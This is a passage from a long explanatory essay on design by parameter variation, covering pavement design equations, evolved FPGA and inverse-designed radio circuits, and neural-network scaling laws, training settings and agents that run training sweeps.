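Part of the error came from how the researchers had estimated soil stiffness. They had inferred it from how far a road sagged under a falling weight, which gave values averaging about 4.5 times those from laboratory tests. In the 1986 equation, predicted traffic rises with the 2.32 power of soil stiffness, so that difference alone multiplies the prediction by about 32. With laboratory values, which were available for 106 sections, only 3 per cent of the predictions were more than 100 times too high, though another 41 per cent were between 2 and 100 times too high.

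The test also had weaknesses. The states had estimated most of the traffic and often the initial smoothness. In 95 of the 244 sections, the measured loss of serviceability was smaller than the average scatter at Ottawa. But bad data probably don't explain everything. When Daleiden and colleagues refitted the same form of equation to the new roads, it explained at most a quarter of the variation. They could predict the size of the equation's errors much better from a list of variables that included rainfall, days below freezing and soil stiffness. These parameters had been omitted at Ottawa, and the later corrections had evidently not dealt with them properly.

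The 1993 concrete equation did better. About half its predictions were too high and half too low, but they ranged from a small fraction of the estimated traffic to more than ten times as much.

Even a correct prediction of serviceability could leave out the reason a road needed repair. Concrete slabs can shift at a joint and leave a step, which engineers call faulting. This never happened at the joints in the Ottawa test, which all had steel dowels across them, so the test could not show how much faulting occurs without dowels. The guides also did not directly predict cold-weather cracking in asphalt.

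### Calculating the strain and fitting the damage

The Ottawa test also included 18 short bridges, whose behaviour closely matched calculations. Engineers could already calculate the stresses in a beam and use laboratory tests on steel to forecast reasonably well how many load repetitions it would survive. Pavement engineers wanted to do the same for roads.

In the Road Test, asphalt that sagged 0.035 inches in spring under an 18,000-pound axle lasted for about a million such loads on average, while asphalt that sagged 0.073 inches lasted for about 100,000. If engineers could calculate how an untested pavement would bend or stretch, they could use a relation like this to estimate its life.

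This is the idea behind *mechanistic-empirical* design. The designer first proposes a pavement. For each season and axle weight, software calculates the stresses and strains in its layers from the theory of elasticity. Fitted formulas then turn these into damage. A typical one for cracking is

$$N = k_1\,\varepsilon^{-k_2}E^{-k_3}$$

where $N$ is the number of loads the asphalt can take, $\varepsilon$ is the stretching at the bottom of the asphalt layer, $E$ is its stiffness, and the $k$s are constants from tests. If $n$ axles of one kind pass in a season, they use up a fraction $n/N$ of the road's life. The software adds up the fractions and converts the total into an expected amount of cracking. If there is too much cracking, rutting or roughness, the designer changes the materials or thicknesses and tries again.

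In many versions $k_2$ is between 3 and 5, and strain rises roughly in proportion to load. The fourth-power rule therefore makes some physical sense, at least for this kind of cracking.

A designer can use this method to calculate the effect of a higher tyre pressure or a stiffer base than any tried at Ottawa. But the link from strain to damage still comes from observation and might not hold for a new material. An American attempt in the early 1990s to predict asphalt performance entirely from mechanics failed.

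The national version came from NCHRP 1-37A, a project that finished in 2004. Its researchers fitted the damage formulas to monitored roads from every region of the country, a much broader base than one site in Illinois. States can then adjust the constants to match their own roads, as Muthadi set out to do for asphalt in *Local Calibration of the MEPDG for Flexible Pavement Design*. This local calibration can correct formulas that predict too much or too little damage on average, but it helps less with the scatter between similar roads. A good fit to the roads used for calibration also doesn't guarantee good predictions for others, so a state has to test its version on roads it left out of the fit to know how well it works.

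### Why many states kept the old formulas

The older method needs few inputs, and an engineer can work through it by hand. The newer one needs detailed traffic and climate data, laboratory tests of materials, special software and trained staff. When the National Academies surveyed highway agencies for a 2014 review, 48 were using empirical procedures, which had mostly worked reasonably well.

One reason is that the guides included a safety margin. From 1986, designers multiplied the expected traffic by a factor that depended on how sure they wanted to be. In the Federal Highway Administration's example of an asphalt road at 90 per cent reliability, the factor is about 3.8. That covers ordinary scatter, but not the worst errors that Daleiden and colleagues found for asphalt. They also found that the concrete equation, at 95 per cent reliability, was conservative for most of their sections.

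States also corrected the formulas as they gained experience. Auburn University's *Flexible Pavement Design* reports that Alabama raised the value of an inch of asphalt from 0.44 to 0.54, and Washington raised it to 0.50. For the same structural number, this made the asphalt 18.5 and 12 per cent thinner, respectively. The original value had apparently been too cautious in these states. Engineers have time to make such corrections because roads usually wear out gradually and can be resurfaced. Even so, in *The Long-Term Pavement Performance Program* (2015), the Federal Highway Administration recalled that the design models had worked reasonably well in some cases but in others had produced roads so over- or underdesigned that they strained state budgets.

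The newer method has not replaced the older one. Applied Pavement Technology's *Implementation of AASHTO Pavement ME Design* (2025) reports that three agencies had fully adopted it in 2014 and about 16 in 2019, but that the number fell between 2020 and 2022. At meetings in 2023 and 2024, summarised in Uhlmeyer's *Pavement Design Peer Exchange Webinar* (2025), 18 state agencies reported using the newer method for new roads and 23 reported using the 1993 guide, with some using both. States named local calibration and staffing among the obstacles to the newer method. They mostly used the 1993 guide to design repairs, and a few still designed new roads with the 1972 version.

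## Circuits designed by search algorithms

Highway engineers chose every layer of the Ottawa test roads, so when a section cracked they knew what it contained and what each layer was for. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, deliberately gave up that kind of knowledge. In the mid-1990s he let a search algorithm configure a small part of a programmable chip, judging each attempt only by how well it worked. The resulting circuit worked, but he could not fully explain how. Radio engineers now use a similar search to lay out the metal on wireless chips. These layouts look just as strange, but engineers can check them in a simulator before building them.

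### Telling two tones apart

Thompson's chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells. The user loads a string of bits that sets what each cell does and which neighbours it takes input from. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a 10-by-10 corner of a 64-by-64 grid. Configuring that corner took 1,800 bits.

The circuit had to distinguish two square waves, at 1 and 10 kilohertz, by giving a steady 5 volts for one and a steady 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 cells could not do it.

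He used a genetic algorithm, a search loosely modelled on natural selection. It started with 50 random strings of bits, loaded each one onto the real chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. For each burst $t$, an instrument added up the output voltage over time to give a total $i_t$. The score was

$$F = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

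where $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the bursts at 1 and 10 kilohertz. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are nearly equal, and Thompson set them so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. The score rises with the gap between the average outputs for the two tones, so even a slight improvement counts. Earlier attempts had failed because the test looked only at whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1.

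The algorithm copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It bred the other 49 from high-scoring parents, usually by splicing two strings together, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each.

The best of the first 50 circuits gave 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit more or less copied its input. Around generation 2,550, the output had a shape that Thompson thought would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer", but the score kept rising. The last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100, and he stopped the run at generation 5,000. The run took two to three weeks because each of the roughly 250,000 tests lasted five seconds. There are $2^{1800}$ possible strings, a number with 542 digits, so the algorithm tried almost none of them.

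### The cells with no path to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every wire that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half the circuit. A program then picked cells at random and fixed each one at a constant value, keeping the change if the score did not drop. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no path to the output. Fixing one in the bottom right-hand corner badly disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used its result.

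Some cells in the top left-hand corner each had an effect too small for the program to detect. Once the program held them all constant, though, the circuit was noticeably worse, and Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to find out which ones mattered. Anyone modifying such a circuit in small steps could therefore end up with a faulty circuit even if every step passed its test.

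Thompson first suspected that the unconnected cells acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. He and his colleague Paul Layzell later learned much more by drawing the circuit as if its cells were ordinary logic gates. When the input goes high, most of the circuit settles into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds, and a separate loop holds the output at its previous value. The output can change only when the input drops again, and takes the right value within 200 nanoseconds.

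The circuit distinguishes a pulse of 50 microseconds from one of 500, but Thompson and Layzell found no activity during the pulse. Its power consumption fell to the resting level, and a detector they built for very short signals picked up nothing. The circuit did not work in simulation or when they rebuilt it from separate small chips. Their best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, which changes how the circuit starts up afterwards.

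They understood the next stage much better. After the pulse, part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and the rest turns that difference into a steady output. This depends on the exact delays along a few connections. The signals on those connections pass beside or through the unconnected cells, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as tampering with the cells.

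A circuit with feedback may run normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, and a five-second test would almost certainly miss this fault. Thompson and Layzell also showed that the fault was very unlikely in their circuit, because every high pulse forces the circuit back to the same logic state. They established this without knowing how the circuit measured time, and no practical amount of testing could have given the same assurance.

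### Moving, heating and cooling the circuit

During the run, the chip stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C. At that temperature the finished circuit had a comfortable margin, giving a steady 5 volts for input frequencies above about 4.5 kilohertz and 0 volts for those below about 1.6. Thompson then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. He also loaded the same bits elsewhere.

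| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Another 10-by-10 region of the same chip | The best circuit's score fell by about 7% |
| Another chip of the same model | Performance got worse |
| Chip at 43.0°C | Output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts |
| Chip at 23.5°C | Output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts |

A table of every string of bits Thompson tested, with its score, would have held about 250,000 results, but nobody could have used it to predict any of these changes. Every test used the same patch of silicon at nearly the same temperature, so position and temperature were omitted parameters, like the stiffness of Durand's propeller blades. Patches of silicon differ slightly in their delays and capacitances, and the bits do not record those differences.

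The table would also have had large gaps, because the algorithm mostly tested descendants of circuits that had already done well. Those related circuits were still useful. When Thompson moved the whole final population to the new region, another member came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Consolidated had no comparable set of closely related designs for the Davis wing.

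Human designers usually avoid this problem by restricting what a circuit may do. As Gordon and Bentley explain in *On Evolvable Hardware*, digital designers make each step wait until the gates have settled fully high or low, usually with a clock. The manufacturer guarantees that the chip will behave this way over a stated range of conditions, so the design works on any chip of that type. Thompson dropped these restrictions to see what the silicon could do without them, which probably gave him a smaller circuit but meant he lost the guarantee.

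### Searching on several chips at once

His remedy was to vary the omitted parameters during the search. In 1996 he planned to test each string on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The version he built, which he called the Evolvatron, used five. According to Gordon and Bentley, he listed seven things that affected the original circuit:

- temperature
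- power supply
- variations in manufacture
- packaging
- electronic surroundings
- the load on the output
- position on the chip

He then evolved the final population from the first experiment further on five chips kept at the limits of these conditions. Four out of five cases showed some robustness. This is encouraging, though testing at the limits doesn't guarantee that a circuit will work well at every combination of conditions in between.

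It also helps only with conditions that someone has thought to list. Jon Bird and Layzell ran a search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal, but one of the resulting circuits instead picked up radio noise from a nearby computer. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that they found even the circuits that worked as intended hard to analyse.

This line of research stalled when the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip. Chip makers then kept the meaning of the configuration bits secret until engineers worked it out for a cheap modern chip. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes using that chip to repeat some of the early experiments.

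A simple hand-made oscillator ran on all four chips of the same model, at frequencies between 9.37 and 9.91 megahertz, a spread of about 6 per cent. An oscillator found by search on one chip gave no output on two of the three other chips tested and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency enormously before the output failed, although it recovered on cooling. This oscillator may be an especially fragile example, because the search scored each circuit on only one second of output and this one was unsteady even on the original chip.

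Running the search in a simulator avoids dependence on one particular chip, but the simulator may leave things out too. John Koza's group designed many circuits this way. According to Gordon and Bentley, the group could not build them because the simulator allowed currents far too high for real components. The simulator also assumed a temperature of exactly 27°C. A search will use whatever the simulator permits, so the simulator must be accurate about everything that affects the result.

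### Metal layouts for wireless chips

Engineers are in a much better position with the metal parts of a radio chip. Transistors amplify the signal, and the metal between them filters it, splits it or passes it on with as little reflection as possible. At tens of gigahertz, the metal's exact shape matters a great deal. Designers traditionally start from a textbook shape, such as a spiral or a straight line, and adjust its dimensions.

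Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University instead divides the area into a grid of tiles, each of which can be metal or empty. The designer specifies the desired behaviour, and an algorithm searches for a pattern that produces it. Engineers call this *inverse design*. Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues described a general version in *Nature Communications* in December 2024.

The physical theory here is Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. A simulator can solve them for any pattern of tiles, but too slowly to try millions of patterns. Engineers therefore simulate a large sample and train a neural network to predict the results for other patterns. The search algorithm uses these quick predictions to choose promising patterns, which engineers then check with a full simulation.

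Zhou, Bannister and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and the University of Surrey, followed this approach in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design* (2026). They used a grid of 13 by 13 tiles, which allows about $7\times10^{50}$ patterns. They simulated 100,000 random patterns, then rotated and mirrored them to get another 300,000 examples. Their network predicts how much of a signal a pattern lets through and how much it reflects at 19 frequencies. Its average error on patterns held back from training was 3.2 per cent. They then used the network with a genetic algorithm to find a filter that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones.

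The trained network is a performance map fitted to calculated results. Vincenti allowed for the use of calculated results when he noted that engineers with a good theory can vary the parameters on paper. A search for the best predicted score tends to pick layouts whose predicted scores are too high. Engineers can detect this error by simulating the chosen layout in full.

Zhou and colleagues also built their filter, and its measured behaviour agreed very well with the simulation. It lost at most about 8 per cent of the signal's power up to 7 gigahertz, and let through less than a hundredth of the power above 9.5 gigahertz.

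The Princeton group has mostly applied the method to amplifiers. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives* (2023) describes an amplifier that handles several gigabits of data a second. *K-TRAIL* (2026), a paper on a related design method, cites later amplifiers from the group that cover frequencies between 30 and 120 gigahertz. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* reports that the group's method finds a layout in minutes, while conventional algorithms may take weeks.

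### What people understand about the layouts

Sengupta said of these patterns, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," according to The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. He also warned that the AI produces faulty designs as well as efficient ones, so people still have to check them, as Electronics For You reports in *AI Driven Design of Advanced Wireless Chips*.

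Measurements may partly explain how such a circuit works. Zhou and colleagues moved a small glass probe over their filter and mapped the electric field above it. At the frequencies the filter passes, the signal followed a continuous path of tiles from input to output, some of them touching only at their corners. Near the cut-off frequency, standing waves formed. At 10 gigahertz, the field was concentrated near the input and little power got through. The patterns resembled those of a conventional filter made from parallel metal strips, although the algorithm was not programmed to produce one. The resemblance is loose, but it gives a designer a rough idea of the mechanism.

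An engineer can change the design without knowing what each tile is for. If the engineer wants to remove one tile to make room for another component, the simulator can calculate what the altered layout will do. No one has explained the design, but the theory needed to predict the effect of changing it is available and well tested.

Thompson had no such theory he could use. The physics of silicon was well known, but he pointed out that designing his circuit on paper would have required equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Some values in those equations differ from chip to chip, and nobody had measured them. He could learn what changing a bit would do only by loading the change onto the chip and testing it, and the result held only for that chip at around the temperature of the test.

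The radio simulator has limits as well. It needs accurate figures for the metal and the insulating layers, and it covers the metal layout but not the transistors around it. An engineer also has to simulate every frequency that matters. Small manufacturing errors seem to matter less than they did for Thompson. *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's inverse-designed devices keep working well despite small variations, though that might not hold for every layout.

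### Repairing a faulty layout

The simulator can show that a layout fails, but an engineer still has to think of a change that might fix it. Zhou and Sengupta (2026) note in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* that there is no established method for finding such a change. They tried using Claude Opus 5.5, an AI language model from Anthropic, for this task with all its tools switched off.

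The model first received 22 layouts as text, with instructions to describe each one as a circuit of familiar parts. It traced the main connections correctly every time. The responses it predicted for the layouts had roughly the right shape but were typically about 16 per cent too low in frequency. Most of the error came from the circuits it proposed, not from its arithmetic.

The model then had to repair seven layouts that had failed their specifications. For each, it could change at most 12 of the 324 tiles and run five simulations. It improved all seven, and five then met their specifications. In one layout, it identified a block of metal connected only to ground and changed two tiles to connect the block to the signal path instead. The original layout lost about 17 per cent of the signal's power. The model predicted that its change would cut the loss to 9 per cent, and the simulation showed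 a loss of 10 per cent.

Zhou and Sengupta ran each repair only once and did not compare the model with a simple search given the same number of simulations, so it is hard to tell how much the model's analysis of the circuit helped. It probably helped somewhat, since the model's first change improved every layout without using simulations of any of its own edits. But only two of those first changes met the specification. The model also underestimated the simulated losses at 80 gigahertz by about a quarter. Without the simulator, an engineer who trusted the model would have accepted some layouts that did not work.

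### From single structures to whole chips

By 2026 engineers were using the method in various kinds of working hardware. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) describes a Chalmers amplifier in which a single tiled structure does several jobs usually done by separate parts. Between 1.9 and 2.5 gigahertz, the amplifier turned 51 to 63 per cent of the power supplied into radio signal at peak output.

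Designing circuits with several layers of metal is harder. A modern chip can have up to two dozen layers, but the early Princeton work used only one, according to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026). Chenna, a researcher at USC Viterbi, designs multilayer layouts by running a search directly on physical simulations. This method needs no neural network or training examples, but it takes a lot of computing time.

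Tiles may not remain the standard way to describe a layout. *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization* (2026) points out that changing arbitrary tiles can break a connection or violate the factory's rules, especially when there are several layers. Its method adjusts local features of a shape instead, and in its tests this gave better results than searching tile by tile. Sengupta next aims to link several structures together and eventually have the AI design whole wireless chips.

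## Training settings and scaling laws for neural networks

Zhou and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how radio layouts would behave. Training such a network requires choosing its size, the amount of data and several training settings, and nobody can calculate the best values from first principles. A poor choice is expensive for the networks behind chatbots, because one training run can cost many millions of dollars. Developers therefore train many smaller models with different sizes, amounts of data and settings, fit curves to the results, and use the curves to plan the large run. Much of what they know about training large models comes from this kind of parameter variation.

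### A formula for loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions of a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure of these predictions with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model is given the first three words and assigns "chocolate" a probability of 0.2, the loss on this token is $-\ln 0.2$, or about 1.6. The model's *loss* is the average over all the tokens in a long text it was not trained on, and lower is better.

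The usual formula for loss is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can have a larger model or more data, but not both.

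Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. They used it to compare Gopher, a model DeepMind already had, with a smaller one called Chinchilla that would cost about the same to train:

| | Weights | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
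|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little data. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on most tests. Chinchilla's design was an extrapolation, because the largest model in the sweep had about 16 billion weights and the longest run used 500 billion tokens.

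In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from one of DeepMind's charts, refitted the formula, and got different constants. With these constants, the two predictions are 2.00 and 1.97, so Chinchilla still does better, but by about half as much.

### Why two sweeps gave different advice

Gopher was trained on too little data partly because of an earlier sweep. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that loss fell along smooth power laws. They advised developers with ten times the computing budget to make the model about five times larger but less than double the amount of data. For the same increase in budget, Hoffmann's group advised roughly tripling both.

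Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to how OpenAI had lowered the learning rate during training. The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers normally raise it gradually at the start (the warm-up) and lower it towards the end. Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), tested this explanation by reproducing the OpenAI result and then changing one choice at a time. They found that how OpenAI lowered the learning rate mattered little. Three other choices explained the difference: OpenAI had left the final layer out when it counted computation, had used the same warm-up for every model, and had not tuned the training settings separately for each model size.

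OpenAI's warm-up raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps of each run, or 1.6 billion tokens at its batch size. By Hoffmann's results, a model with 10 million weights should be trained on only about 200 million tokens, so its training would end before the warm-up did. This penalised short runs and made a very small model trained for a long time appear to be the best choice at small compute budgets. The best size then seemed to grow too quickly as the budget rose. Leaving out the final layer's computation biased the result in the same direction, because that layer accounts for a large share of the computation in a small model. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), also traced much of the gap to how OpenAI had counted weights.

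OpenAI's measurements were sound for models trained the way it trained them. But the fixed settings suited some model sizes better than others, which distorted the trend that developers wanted to extrapolate. A few more runs with a shorter warm-up would have revealed this interaction. Judging by the published record, the main consequence was that money was spent on models too large for their data.

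### The Step Law sweep

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, looked for the best learning rate and the best *batch size*, the number of tokens the model reads before each step. They trained 3,700 models from scratch, using nearly a million hours of processor time and about 100 trillion tokens. The main models had between 60 million and 1 billion weights and read between 2 billion and 100 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, the group tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes, training 120 models for the largest combination.

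The loss formed a smooth bowl with a fairly flat bottom, and the best settings followed simple rules, which the group calls the Step Law:

$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}, \qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

Here $\eta$ is the peak learning rate and $B$ is the batch size in tokens. Larger models need a lower learning rate, and longer training allows a higher one. (According to one sentence in the paper, the best learning rate rises with model size, but the fitted exponent is negative.) The best batch size depends almost entirely on the amount of data.

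Li and colleagues tested their rules on a combination they had held back, 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. The rules gave a learning rate of 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens, which produced a loss 0.09 per cent above the lowest found in an exhaustive search. Three older rules gave losses about 0.9 per cent above that minimum, and one from Porian's group gave a loss 0.37 per cent above it. The loss is nearly flat around the best settings, so a moderately wrong learning rate raises it only a little. Still, a 0.9 per cent reduction is worthwhile, since the predicted gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is only about 3 per cent. Li's rules also came within 0.25 per cent of the best loss on training data with much more computer code, and within 0.5 per cent on models that use only some of their weights for each token.

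It is unclear whether the Step Law's rules hold for the largest models. Meta trained the biggest version of Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, 150 times the most used in the sweep. At that size the Step Law gives a learning rate of 0.000105 and a batch of 19 million tokens. Meta reported a learning rate of 0.00008 and batches of up to 16 million tokens. These values are close, but that only shows that the rules agree with what Meta's engineers chose, which may not have been the best settings.

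The rules also depend on choices that Li and colleagues mostly kept fixed. The best peak learning rate was lower when they reduced the rate to a tenth of its peak by the end of training, as many developers did, than when they reduced it to a fixed small value. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) argues that a comparison with the Step Law is meaningful only if the schedule and the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into changes of weight, both match.

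Hoffmann's formula omits these settings, so it describes models whose developers have already tuned the settings reasonably well. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a version that splits $D$ into the number of steps and the batch size, and correctly recovers how the best batch size grows.

### Carrying settings across sizes by theory

In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues derived and then tested a way to keep the best learning rate constant as a model grows. They call it maximal update parametrisation, or μP.

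The central argument is short. A unit inside the network adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight, where $n$ is the width of the network. Before training the weights are random, with a typical size $\sigma$, and their contributions largely cancel, so the total is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. To keep that total steady in a wider network, the developer must shrink $\sigma$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up and do not cancel. With the common optimiser Adam, each weight moves by about $\eta$ per step, and the total moves by about

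$$n\eta$$

The learning rate for these weights therefore has to fall in proportion to $1/n$. A wide network becomes unstable if the rate falls more slowly and barely learns if it falls faster. Once the developer has built these factors into the model, the best setting for a narrow network should also be the best for a wide one.

Yang's group tuned a model of about 40 million weights and used the same settings for one of 6.7 billion, the size of a smaller version of GPT-3. According to *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, the tuning added about 7 per cent to the compute needed for training, and the larger model beat the published figures for that version of GPT-3. The rule is a similarity law for network width, as $V/ND$ was for propeller diameter. A developer who understands its derivation can tell which changes it should hold under.

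Li and colleagues point out that μP and its extensions give no guidance on a different mix of data, a longer run or a different batch size, all of which their own sweep covers. But they started every model with random weights of the same typical size, 0.02, whatever its width, while μP requires that size to shrink as width grows. Part of the exponent of −0.713 may therefore come from this choice. The two rules can't be compared directly, because Li's models also varied in depth, but the μP derivation suggests that a later sweep could vary the initial weight size.

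### The fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The losses did not fit the earlier trend. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities for the correct token of 37, 40 and 47 per cent.

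In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Extending the first line would have given a badly wrong prediction. The scaling formula relates loss to model size and amount of data, while OpenAI's chart relates loss to the date, so the wrong prediction wouldn't show that the formula had failed. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with computing effort on the horizontal axis. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI moved faster along an existing curve or shifted to a lower one.

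Lowering the loss much further through computation alone would take an enormous increase. Under Hoffmann's constants, a model with ten times Chinchilla's weights and ten times its data would take a hundred times the computation and have a loss 0.12 lower than Chinchilla's. The next hundredfold increase would lower the loss by only 0.06. OpenAI's losses were measured on a different text, so these figures do not apply to them, but the gains should also shrink.

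In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers an unexciting explanation that uses both mechanisms. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a store of unused computing power at about the same time. This fits the long flat stretch, in which GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives better evidence that the curve itself can move. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, in a grid like Durand's. Because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text, they compared the models' scores on a set of fairly easy test questions. Newer text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12,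 and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The formula doesn't capture the gain from newer text, because $D$ measures the number of tokens, not their content.

Patel and Han worked at about $10^{19}$ operations, far below the largest runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements do little in small models and much more in large ones. Patel and Han's split between data and recipe may therefore not hold at the frontier. But Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, quoted in 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), says that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than $10^{26}$ operations, often far less. At Anthropic, at least, better methods and data probably account for a good part of the progress.

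OpenAI most likely moved to a new scaling curve with the same general shape. If so, its engineers would have to refit the constants and could not safely plan a 2026 run from a 2023 curve. The size of the break is also uncertain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI had little held-out text to measure on and that it changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the flat stretch may hide some real progress.

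Loss leaves out much of what users care about. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models with downloadable weights, capability at a given loss rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says it has drawbacks as a basis for limits on AI development. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so OpenAI could not have used the curve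 to foresee that a loss of 0.76 would bring new mathematics. The curve also doesn't describe how training changes a model's behaviour.

### Agents that run the sweeps

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program that has an AI agent do this kind of work. The agent edits a 630-line training script, trains a small language model for five minutes and measures its loss in bits per byte, which does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. It keeps the edit if the loss has dropped and otherwise reverts it. VentureBeat reports that the agent ran 126 experiments in one night and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

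In a longer run of two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped, according to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026). Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, and the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

One user worried that so many experiments would "spoil" the validation set, the text on which the agent measures loss. If an agent keeps the best of hundreds of results on the same text, some of those results will be flukes. The result on the larger model is fairly good evidence against this worry, because nanochat, the Karpathy project behind the GPT-2 comparison, measures success with a separate set of tests rather than the loss the agent had been lowering.

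Critics objected that researchers had automated such searches for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested this on Karpathy's task. They gave each method 24 hours of training time and repeated each trial three times. Some methods could change only 14 numbered settings, while others could rewrite the script.

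| Method | Best loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | 0.991 |
| Agent choosing among 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random choice of the 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent rewriting the script (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical search method, on the 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of a classical method and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

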